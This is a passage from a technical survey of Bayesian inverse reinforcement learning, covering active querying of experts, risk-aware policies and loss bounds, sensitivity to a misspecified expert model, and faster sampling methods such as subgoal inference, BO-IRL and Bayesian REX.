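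Researchers still use Objectworld without the GP. In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath ran their sampler for groups of experts on Objectworld, using weighted features. Other Bayesian IRL methods use Gaussian processes to search over reward parameters or as a distribution over Q-values.

Outside IRL, methods for GPs with inducing points have moved beyond the approximation of 2011. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the variational approach that Titsias introduced in 2009, which gives the inducing values u a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance S and optimises both. As *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) explains, this approach keeps the exact GP distribution of the function given u. The variance at a new point becomes

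k(x*,x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k* + k*ᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k*

The last term accounts for uncertainty about u, which GPIRL leaves out. If the rewards of the corridor's two end cells are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of being known exactly, the standard deviation of the middle cell's reward rises from 0.59 to 0.70.

For ordinary regression with Gaussian noise, the best m and S have a closed form. The IRL likelihood is not Gaussian, so fitting m and S would require averaging log P(D | R) over many possible rewards. Estimating that average from ten sampled rewards would take ten soft planning runs at every step, while GPIRL needs one.

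## What the posterior is used for, and when it misleads

An apprentice that just minimizes expected loss needs only the posterior mean. The rest of the distribution is useful when the apprentice can ask the expert for more demonstrations, or when avoiding an unlikely disaster matters more than the average result.

### Asking where the samples disagree

An expert's time is limited, and demonstrations from randomly chosen states often repeat what the observer already knows. In active learning, the observer picks a state, asks what the expert would do there, updates the posterior and picks again. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced this approach to IRL. Its method queries the state where the expert's predicted behaviour varies most across rewards sampled from the posterior.

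Each sampled reward implies a probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert takes action a in state s. Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into K bins. If μ_sa(k) is the share of samples whose probability falls in bin k, the observer queries the state with the highest average entropy:

H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log μ_sa(k)

Here |A| is the number of actions. The entropy is zero when all the samples fall in one bin, and it grows as they spread out.

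In one test, the states were 21 points between −1 and 1, and the reward peaked at 0.15. After a few demonstrations near the two ends, the method queried 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, much like a binary search. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, it needed about a third as many demonstrations as random querying. But it had no clear advantage on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had an independent reward. Lopes and colleagues explain that under such a prior, an answer in one state reveals little about the others, so no way of choosing queries can help much.

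The criterion can also waste questions, because uncertainty about the expert's behaviour is not always uncertainty about the best action. Suppose β is 1, and action a is better than b by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The expert then chooses a either 62% or 82% of the time. With ten bins the entropy is 1 bit, even though the apprentice already knows that a is better. In another state, a is better by 1 with probability 0.9 and worse by 1 with probability 0.1, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The observer therefore asks about the first state and learns nothing that would change the apprentice's policy. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a different example, although the differences between actions in that example are so large that ten bins would hide the effect.

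### Asking where the apprentice could lose most

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, query the state from which the apprentice's policy might lose the most. They measure this with value-at-risk (VaR), a term from finance. The VaR of an uncertain loss Z at level α is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{ z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

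Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. For example, suppose a robot can take a shortcut across a red floor or a detour around it. Five equally probable rewards sampled from the posterior differ in how much they penalize crossing the red floor. The table gives each route's loss relative to the better of the two.

| Policy | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | R₅ | Mean | VaR, α = 0.8 | CVaR, α = 0.8 |
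|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 6 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut with probability 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The shortcut has the lowest mean loss and the lowest VaR. Its VaR would still be 0 if the loss under R₅ were 600, because four of the five losses are 0 and VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the chosen level. CVaR at this level is the worst of the five losses, which is lower for the detour than for the shortcut.

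ActiveVaR, a method by Brown, Cui and Niekum, computes the loss V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R) for every state s and sampled reward R, where π is the optimal policy for the MAP reward estimate. It queries the state where this loss has the highest value at risk (VaR) and stops once the VaR is below a chosen threshold in every state. Users can express the threshold as a percentage of the best possible return.

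On a gridworld with a barrier, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. ActiveVaR's advantage over random queries was small on 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, where the learner showed a path and the human marked its good and bad parts. Brown and colleagues think this was because random queries were already informative there. A method based on information gain learned more from each query on those grids, but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

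ActiveVaR can choose the wrong state to query because the loss from a state includes mistakes made later. Bajgar and colleagues describe a state s₀ where one action has reward 2 and the other −2, and both lead to a state s₁ where one action has reward 10 and the other −10. The observer does not know which action is which. A wrong choice in s₁ loses 20. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in s₀ and chooses wrongly in both states loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. The VaR at level 0.9 is therefore higher in s₀, so the observer queries that state. If both starting states are equally likely, the expected loss is 10.5. Learning the right action in s₀ reduces it only to 9.5, whereas learning the right action in s₁ would reduce it to 1.

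### A guarantee that the questions will end

Bajgar and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only the loss from the apprentice's next action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. For each state s and alternative action a, this immediate regret is

max{ 0, Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π(s)) }

They sort it into three classes: zero, positive but less than (1 − γ)ε, and at least (1 − γ)ε. If E is the list of classes for all states and actions, their criterion, PAC-EIG, chooses the state s that maximises

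I(τ; E | s, D)

This is the expected information gain, the average amount by which seeing the expert's behaviour τ from state s would reduce the entropy of E. For an observer who wants to know the reward itself, such as a biologist, R replaces E.

The goal is a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, meaning that the posterior probability of losing ε or more is at most δ. The threshold for each action is (1 − γ)ε because if every action loses less than that, the discounted losses sum to less than ε.

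The theorem requires finite sets of states and actions, known transition probabilities, a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β, and δ no greater than ½. In each state, the apprentice takes the action that is most likely to be optimal. As long as no policy meets the PAC condition, there must be a state where the apprentice's action may well be optimal but could also be worse than some alternative by at least (1 − γ)ε. A Boltzmann expert would behave differently in these two cases, so seeing its action there provides an expected information gain of at least

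δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / ( 4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| )

where |S| is the number of states. The total uncertainty about E, over all the policies the apprentice might adopt, is at most |S||A|(|A| − 1) log 3. Dividing this by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries:

4 log 3 · |S|²|A|³(|A| − 1)⁴ / ( δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² )

For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 × 10¹² queries. In an experiment with those settings and two possible starting states, Bajgar and colleagues met the PAC condition by the 50th query, and the apprentice's true loss was zero. They used a variant of their method that weights each state's regret by how often the apprentice is expected to visit it. The plain version, for which they proved the theorem, did about as well as ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR also roughly matched their methods on an 8 × 8 grid where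 the agent could start anywhere.

The bound is too loose to help decide how many demonstrations to collect, but it rules out getting stuck. Bajgar and colleagues show that a 2023 method by Kweon and colleagues, which selects the state where the expert's next action is hardest to predict, can get stuck immediately. If the environment contains a jail cell where every action has the same result, the expert acts at random there, and the method selects that cell forever. The 2009 criterion would avoid this because every sampled reward gives the same action probabilities in the cell.

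Bajgar and colleagues describe their result as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already bounded the number of demonstrations that a different active method needs.

Choosing a question takes very little time once the posterior samples are available, but every answer changes the posterior. On the 10 × 10 grid, each new round of MCMC took about five minutes, so 50 queries took about four hours.

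### Bounding the loss of a finished policy

A hospital might want to know how badly a robot could perform before letting it lift patients. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use posterior samples to bound a policy's loss relative to the best policy for the expert's reward. They draw N rewards, compute the policy's loss under each and sort the losses from smallest to largest. The bound is the loss at position

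k = ⌈ Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, k is 961. The simple estimate of the VaR would be the 950th loss, and the extra 11 places allow for sampling error. The formula assumes independent samples, so with the correlated samples of a random walk, the real confidence is lower than 95%.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. It exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine, and was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. An earlier bound, which Syed and Schapire derived without a posterior, exceeded the true loss by 143 with one demonstration. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new bound was with one.

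They also ranked three driving policies using a single demonstration of safe driving. The VaR bound was 0.85 for a careful policy, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A bound based on the worst conceivable reward ranked the careful policy last, because its preference for the right-hand lane differed more visibly from the demonstration than the collisions did.

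### Policies that hedge

An apprentice can also choose its policy to limit the risk. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, present a method, BROIL, that balances the average result against the worst cases. Expressed in terms of losses, it minimises

λ E[Z] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α(Z)

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is the same as planning for the posterior mean, and with λ = 0 only the worst cases count.

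They use CVaR because finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. CVaR can be written as

CVaR_α(Z) = min_σ ( σ + E[max(0, Z − σ)] / (1 − α) )

For a fixed reward, a policy's return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, not counting the time needed to sample the posterior.

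The best policy is often randomised. In the example with the red floor, always taking the detour has a CVaR of 2. Taking the shortcut one time in four reduces it to 1.5, because the possible losses from the two routes then balance. This mixture is optimal under BROIL for any λ below about 0.97. Randomising is a sensible hedge, but it might look strange to someone watching the robot.

In one experiment, the apprentice had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but had a small chance of being very high. The apprentice never replaced anything with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced the parts in the oldest state and sometimes did so earlier.

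A second experiment showed that what a cautious policy does depends on how risk is measured. An expert had demonstrated a route that avoided red cells, but had given no demonstration in another part of the grid. When Brown and colleagues measured risk by the apprentice's own return, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the detour crossed more of them. The most cautious policy avoided red cells altogether when they measured risk relative to the expert's return.

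*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL) uses the posterior to choose policies and, in this experiment, scores them on rewards sampled from that same posterior. This shows that the optimisation works, but not that the posterior is right. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous environments with unknown dynamics by improving the policy in small steps instead of solving a linear programme.

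### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of these methods rely on the likelihood. If it describes the expert badly, more demonstrations can make the posterior narrower without bringing it closer to the true reward.

Suppose the expert in the two-destination problem values A at 1 and B at 0, and the observer knows the value of B. The expert's β is 0.5, so it chooses A 62% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 2 will infer from this rate that A is worth about 0.25. After 1,000 observed choices, the posterior for A's reward has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the true value is more than 20 standard deviations from the mean. If a third destination known to be worth 0.5 opens, an apprentice using this posterior will wrongly prefer it to A. An active learner would make no further queries because the posterior is so narrow, and a cautious policy would not guard against the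 error because the posterior samples do not include the true reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, an error in the rationality parameter β alone does not change the ranking of policies in the environment where the expert acted. They also proved that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward if the expert's most frequent action in every state is the best one, whatever form the expert's mistakes take. By contrast, a model that assumes a perfect expert is not robust to any error.

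Both positive results assume that some reward can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, which is often untrue if the reward depends on only a few features. Brown and Niekum tested their bound with eight features and an expert who acted at random 20% of the time. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds, but with β = 50 the bounds were often below the true loss. At that value, an action whose Q-value is 0.5 below the best is e²⁵ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ times less likely, so a single random slip can outweigh many good choices.

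An error in the discount factor can be worse than an error in β. Suppose the mouse's corridor has crumbs worth 0.3 per step in the left cell and cheese worth 1 in the right cell. A mouse in the left cell should stay if the crumbs are worth more than γ times the cheese, so a short-sighted mouse with γ = 0.2 stays. An observer who assumes γ is 0.9 will conclude that the crumbs are worth at least 0.9, and an apprentice meant to serve the mouse's long-term interests will keep the mouse away from the cheese.

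Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if γ or the transition probabilities are wrong, however small the error. This standard is strict, and they expected small errors to still produce roughly the right policies. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that neither the Boltzmann model nor the two main alternatives, perfect optimality and maximum causal entropy, are robust to small changes in the expert's policy.

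For example, a careless expert might choose A over B only 51% of the time because its β is very low. A habit that shifts two percentage points of its choices to B would then reverse the inferred preference, even if a lot is at stake.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate an expert's reward from its way of planning, so an observer cannot avoid these errors just by trying to infer both. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

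Every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner always maps that reward to that policy. A mouse that runs right along a corridor to reach cheese may like cheese and plan well, hate cheese and always choose the worst available action, or want nothing and have a planner that outputs "run right" for any reward. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in the corridor. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguities that arise when the planner is known.

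A prior that favours simpler explanations gives a sensible explanation and its exact opposite similar probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take the simplest pair of planner p and reward R that explains the behaviour. A program can apply p to R to get the policy, then output a planner that always returns that policy and a reward of zero. This adds only a few lines of code, so the explanation in which the agent wants nothing is almost as simple as the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both p and R also adds almost nothing. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original, so no later observation changes the ratio of their probabilities.

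Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. This claim is a conjecture, and all the complexity comparisons assume a reasonable programming language. The argument leaves IRL possible but shows that it needs what they call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a mistake and cannot come from observation. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is one such assumption. If β could be −2 in the two-destination problem, the rewards (0,1) would explain an expert's choice of A as well as (1,0) does with β = 2.

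### What the proposed remedies assume

Inferring β along with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did, removes the need to guess how reliable the expert is. This approach still assumes that mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward, in the way the Boltzmann formula predicts, and that β is positive and the same in every state. The observer also needs a prior or some known rewards to separate β from the scale of the rewards.

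According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the method of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) uses Bayesian inference to identify an agent's preferences together with its systematic biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter might value a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its size. On day 0, it would plan to wait for 15 on day 11 instead of taking 10 on day 10, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. On day 10, it would take the 10, because 10 is more than 15/2. An agent with a constant γ and a fixed reward would not change its mind like this, so the reversal is evidence of the bias.

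An observer can therefore use behaviour to distinguish between planners after narrowing them to a short list. The method assumes that the list includes the expert's real biases and describes them accurately. Someone also has to decide whether the agent's plan or its final choice shows what it really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a more flexible method, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts its many parameters to fit the behaviour. It has to assume that the real planner is close to the starting point.

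Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) addressed occasional bad demonstrations. Brown, Niekum and Petrik describe their method as inferring a posterior that is robust to a small number of them. The simplest likelihood with this property assumes that the expert follows the Boltzmann model most of the time and acts at random with a small probability η:

P(a|s) = (1 − η) exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(βQ*(s,a')) + η/|A|

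With η = 0.05 and four actions, every action has a probability of at least 0.0125, so one slip can reduce a reward's likelihood by a factor of at most 80, instead of 7 × 10¹⁰. This works if bad actions are rare and unrelated to each other. But the short-sighted mouse stays with the crumbs every time, so even with this likelihood the observer would conclude that it prefers the crumbs to the cheese.

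## Solving the planning problem less often

PolicyWalk is slow because it takes many steps, and each one can require planning. Later methods take fewer steps, plan for fewer reward functions, divide the work among processors, or compute a likelihood without Q-values.

### Staying close to the expert

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, reduced the number of steps. Suppose an observer has watched the expert in only one room of a house. Changing the reward of a cell in a distant room barely alters the likelihood, so PolicyWalk accepts almost every such change. The rewards there drift up and down, and PolicyWalk keeps computing Q-values for changes from which the observer learns nothing.

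Michini and How's version mostly changes states that resemble those the expert visited. It gives each state a relevance score,

relevance(s) = (1/Z) Σ_s'∈D k(s,s')

where the kernel k measures how similar two states are, the sum runs over the demonstrated states, and Z scales the highest score to 1. At each step the algorithm draws a state at random, keeps it with a probability equal to its relevance, and otherwise draws again. It then raises or lowers that state's reward, replans, and accepts or rejects the change.

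They also added a cooling schedule, which changes the acceptance probability to

min{ 1, (P(R' | D) / P(R | D))^(1/T) }

and lowers T as the walk goes on, so that the walk increasingly refuses to move downhill.

Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), tested both changes on a 15 × 15 grid divided into five rooms. An expert who chose the best action 95% of the time, and a random one otherwise, gave 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The original method settled after about 600 steps of the walk, with a reward whose optimal policy disagreed with about 500 of the 5,000 demonstrated actions. Even the true reward's optimal policy would disagree with roughly 190, because the expert made mistakes. Cooling made the method settle about three times as fast. Adding the relevance scores made it about ten times as fast as the original and halved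 the number of disagreements. With a narrow kernel, which concentrated on the visited cells, the method settled fastest but fitted the demonstrations less well than with a wide one.

These changes lose most of the information about uncertainty. Michini set 1/T to 25 at the start and raised it from there. At that starting value, a proposal half as probable as the current reward, which PolicyWalk would accept half the time, has about a 3 in 100 million chance of being accepted, so the walk becomes a search for a peak of the posterior. The relevance scores would not distort the posterior on their own, because they do not depend on the current reward, but in a run of realistic length the distant cells keep their starting value of zero. The samples then all assign the same rewards to the rooms where the observer knows least, which would mislead an active learner looking for disagreement between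 samples.

### One planning run per subgoal

Michini and How's next method, Bayesian nonparametric IRL, restricts each candidate reward to a subgoal, meaning a fixed positive reward in one state and zero everywhere else. Because the expert may pursue different subgoals at different times, the method also sorts the demonstrated actions into groups with one subgoal each. For example, a mouse that runs right for cheese and then left to its nest will step both ways from the middle cell. The 2007 model can explain this only if the mouse is nearly indifferent between the two directions there, whereas two subgoals explain every step.

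The algorithm works as follows:

1. List the distinct states in the demonstrations. Only these can be subgoals.
2. Plan once for each of them and store the Q-values.
3. For each demonstrated action, draw a group, weighting each group by its prior probability and by the Boltzmann probability of the action under its subgoal.
4. For each group, draw a new subgoal from the list, weighting each candidate by its prior and by the probability of all the group's actions.
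5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

This is Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. The prior over groups is the Chinese restaurant process. An action joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant η. If η is 1 and nine actions are already in groups of six and three, the tenth joins the group of six with probability 0.6, joins the group of three with probability 0.3, and starts a third group with probability 0.1. The observer therefore doesn't have to fix the number of subgoals in advance.

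Steps 3 and 4 only look up stored Q-values, so the method needs at most one planning run per distinct demonstrated state, however many samples the observer draws. On the 400-cell grid where the 2007 method took more than five minutes, Michini reports 15.3 seconds of planning followed by 0.21 seconds per iteration, for a total of 17.4 seconds. In another test, the expert visited three places and returned to its starting point. The subgoal method found all four destinations, while three methods that infer a single reward, including the 2007 one, never fitted the demonstrations.

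A subgoal identifies where the expert was going, but not how much it wanted to get there or what it was avoiding. It also has to be a state the expert reached. Each new demonstrated state adds a planning run, so the method loses its advantage when there are many demonstrations and the expert has only one goal.

Since the list of subgoals is known before sampling starts, the planning runs can be done in parallel, which is impossible for PolicyWalk. Michini also made each run smaller by using real-time dynamic programming, which starts value iteration on only the demonstrated states and their immediate neighbours. It then simulates an agent that follows the resulting values, adds any new states the agent meets together with their neighbours, and repeats until the agent meets no new states. On grids of more than 1,000 cells, this was roughly ten times as fast as planning over every cell and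 produced only slightly worse policies. Using 25 processor cores reduced the time further, and Michini ran the method on grids of up to a million cells.

For a small helicopter with four rotors, even that was not enough. A model of its motion in two dimensions has six state variables, and a reasonably fine grid over them would have more than 10¹⁰ cells. Michini replaced the Q-values with a simple controller that flies straight towards the subgoal g. If the controller would choose the action a_c(s,g), the likelihood is

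P(a | s,g) ∝ exp(−β |a − a_c(s,g)|)

so an action counts as evidence for a subgoal if it resembles what the controller would do. A person carried a switched-off helicopter around a square by hand. In about three seconds the algorithm found the four corners, and a real helicopter then flew between them. With recorded tracks of pedestrians in a university building, the same likelihood found the four main destinations and one spurious one, which Michini attributes to noisy velocity measurements.

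This removes planning completely, provided that someone can supply a controller. For tasks without one, Michini represented each subgoal as a Gaussian process with a single training point, which spreads the reward over nearby states, and used other Gaussian processes to approximate the Q-values. Given 30 seconds of driving with a remote-controlled car and a model of how its tyres slip, the method identified stopping, driving straight, ordinary left and right turns, and drifting left and right turns. The number of subgoals it finds also depends on β, which sets how close to perfect the driver is assumed to be. If the driver is assumed to be nearly random, the method finds only one subgoal because noise can explain everything, but if the driver is assumed to be perfect, it treats mistakes as subgoals.

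### Dividing the demonstrations among processors

The sampler that Katupilla and Lakshminath published in July 2026 uses the same restaurant prior to group whole trajectories by expert. Each group has a full set of feature weights instead of a subgoal, so the candidates are not known in advance and every new set of weights needs a planning run. Using several processors divides these runs among them but, if anything, increases the total, because each worker updates its own copy of every group's weights.

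The loss of accuracy reported earlier for eight and 16 workers also appeared with four workers, but not with two. Two workers were 2.76 times as fast as one and grouped the trajectories slightly better, scoring 0.91 against 0.80. (The speedup exceeds two because of the one-off time needed to compile the program.) Four workers were 4.24 times as fast as one, but the score fell to 0.46. The merging step puts two sets of weights in the same group only if they agree to within a millionth, and with 16 workers it reported 16 to 18 groups instead of two.

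The test had only 20 trajectories, so 16 workers had one or two each. A worker accepts or rejects new weights using only its own share, so it samples from a posterior based on a fraction of the data. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose a central process for updating the weights, which could fix both this problem and the merging if it used all the trajectories.

Even without parallel workers, the sampler could group trajectories correctly and still infer inaccurate rewards. In the 500-sweep run that sorted every trajectory correctly, the average distance between the true and inferred weights, both scaled to length 1, was 1.36, close to the 1.41 between two such vectors at right angles. Some of this error was unavoidable, because two of the colours that the features described were missing from the grid, so no demonstration could reveal their weights. With three kinds of expert, which often behaved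 alike despite having different rewards, the sampler found the right number of groups but scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on assigning trajectories to them.

### Choosing which rewards to test

A random walk uses each planning run for a single decision, whereas Bayesian optimisation uses all the results so far to decide what to try next. It is a standard way of minimising a function that takes a long time to evaluate. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to IRL in a method called BO-IRL.

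The function in question is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is low for rewards that explain them well. Its input is a vector θ of reward parameters. After planning for a few values of θ, BO-IRL fits a Gaussian process to the results. For any untested θ, the GP predicts the negative log-likelihood with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The algorithm then plans for the θ with the highest expected improvement,

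EI(θ) = σ [ zΦ(z) + φ(z) ], where z = (best value so far − μ) / σ

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. Suppose the best value so far is 10. A candidate with a predicted value of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.5. One with a predicted value of 11 and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, so BO-IRL tests it first, even though it is probably worse.

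In BO-IRL, the GP represents the likelihood as a function of the reward's parameters, whereas in GPIRL it represents the reward as a function of a state's features. The uncertainty of BO-IRL's GP is about likelihood values that haven't been computed yet, and more planning runs would remove it. The posterior's uncertainty is about what the expert wants, and only more demonstrations or other evidence can reduce it. One could combine the GP's predictions with a prior to approximate the posterior, but BO-IRL itself returns the best rewards it has found and a map of the likelihood.

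Balakrishnan and colleagues' first attempt failed because standard kernels assume that similar likelihoods belong to nearby parameters. Adding 5 to every reward in the mouse's corridor leaves the mouse's behaviour unchanged, yet it moves the reward a long way in parameter space. Their solution was to describe each reward by how strongly it favours the expert's path τ over a set F of random paths with the same start and length:

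ρ(θ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / [ exp(R_θ(τ)) + Σ_τ'∈F exp(R_θ(τ')) ]

R_θ(τ) is the discounted total reward along the path. Suppose the expert mouse goes from the left cell to the middle and then the right, while the only random path stays in the left cell for all three steps. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the totals are 0.81 and 0, so ρ is 0.69. Adding 5 to every reward adds 13.55 to both totals and leaves ρ at 0.69. Reward shaping also cancels if the paths are long or end in the same state. With several expert paths, each reward function is represented by a list of ρ values, and an ordinary kernel compares the lists.

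Computing ρ only requires adding up rewards along recorded and simulated paths, so BO-IRL can compare two reward functions without planning for either. However, two reward functions that differ only in places none of the paths visit have the same ρ, even though their likelihoods may differ.

Balakrishnan and colleagues counted the iterations each method needed to find a reward whose policy did as well as the expert. On a 6 × 6 grid, BO-IRL took 16 on average and the 2007 method took 631, but BO-IRL succeeded in 70% of trials and the 2007 method in 80%. On a model of the road network of Börlange in Sweden, with 20,199 states and simulated drivers, BO-IRL needed 2 iterations and always succeeded, while the 2007 method needed 98 and succeeded in 80% of trials. These counts measure only how quickly a method finds a good reward. On 54 real trips from the same town, the standard kernels found slightly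 better likelihoods than the new kernel. BO-IRL also found several separate regions of good rewards, whereas the 2007 method's samples stayed near one.

A reward with a higher likelihood can produce worse behaviour. In one experiment, a robot had to move its gripper to a target, and the unknown parameters were a distance from the target and a penalty for being further away than that. By the 11th iteration, BO-IRL had found a small distance, and the robot learned to reach the target. By the 90th, it had found a reward with a higher likelihood but a much larger distance, so the robot could stop well short of the target without a penalty, and it succeeded less often.

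BO-IRL learned only two or three parameters in each test. The space the GP has to cover grows rapidly with each added parameter, and Balakrishnan and colleagues left larger reward spaces to future work.

### Rankings instead of choices

An expert's action is informative because the expert chose it over the alternatives, and working out the value of those alternatives requires planning. If a person instead ranks two complete recordings of behaviour, both alternatives are already recorded, so the likelihood can be computed without planning. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) used this approach. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed it further and named it Bayesian REX, for "reward extrapolation".

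The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. The probability that a person prefers path τ_j to path τ_i is

P(τ_j preferred) = exp(βR(τ_j)) / [ exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j)) ]

where R(τ) is now the plain sum of the rewards along the path. If one recording shows the mouse at the cheese for three steps and another for one, with a reward of 1 per step and β = 1, a person who shares the mouse's tastes prefers the first recording with probability 0.88.

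With a neural network as the reward function, each proposal would still mean running the network on every frame of every recording. Brown and colleagues therefore train the network first and then freeze everything except its last layer. The reward becomes a weighted sum of learned features, R(s) = wᵀφ(s), and so does the total for a path:

R(τ) = wᵀ Σ_s∈τ φ(s) = wᵀΦ_τ

The program computes each Φ_τ once and stores it. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, testing new weights takes 12 dot products, or 768 multiplications.

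For Atari video games, a laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues estimate that one sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, or over a century for 100,000 samples. Because the samples are steps of a random walk, far fewer than 100,000 are independent. Planning is still necessary, but only once, after sampling, when the apprentice trains a policy for the posterior mean or the MAP reward.

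The table shows the average game scores of these policies. The demonstrations came from a partly trained player, and the algorithms had no access to the score. T-REX, an earlier method, also learns from rankings but returns a point estimate.

| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | MAP | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
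| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both Bayesian policies beat the best demonstration in every game, which copying the demonstrations could not achieve. The mean did much better than the MAP estimate in Enduro, but the two were close in Breakout and Beam Rider.

Brown and colleagues also compared Bayesian REX with Bayesian IRL on 6 × 6 gridworlds small enough for repeated planning. The figures are the average value lost, so lower is better.

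| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal paths | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random paths | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random paths | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal paths ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

Ten ranked random paths were about as useful as ten optimal ones. Bayesian IRL did badly on random paths because it treated them as the choices of a nearly perfect expert (β = 50). When every demonstration was optimal, Bayesian REX could only rank the demonstrations above random paths, and it stopped improving.

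The method therefore depends on rankings of behaviour that varies in quality. The Atari tests used all 66 pairs of the 12 demonstrations, ranked without error by the true game score. The method depends just as much on the features, which Brown and colleagues trained to predict the player's actions, the next frame and the time between two frames, to reconstruct the image, and to reproduce the rankings. Leaving out the rankings at this stage reduced the score in Enduro to zero and in Beam Rider to below 200. Once the features are frozen, the posterior covers only the weights of the last layer, so no sampled reward function can represent a preference that the features leave out.

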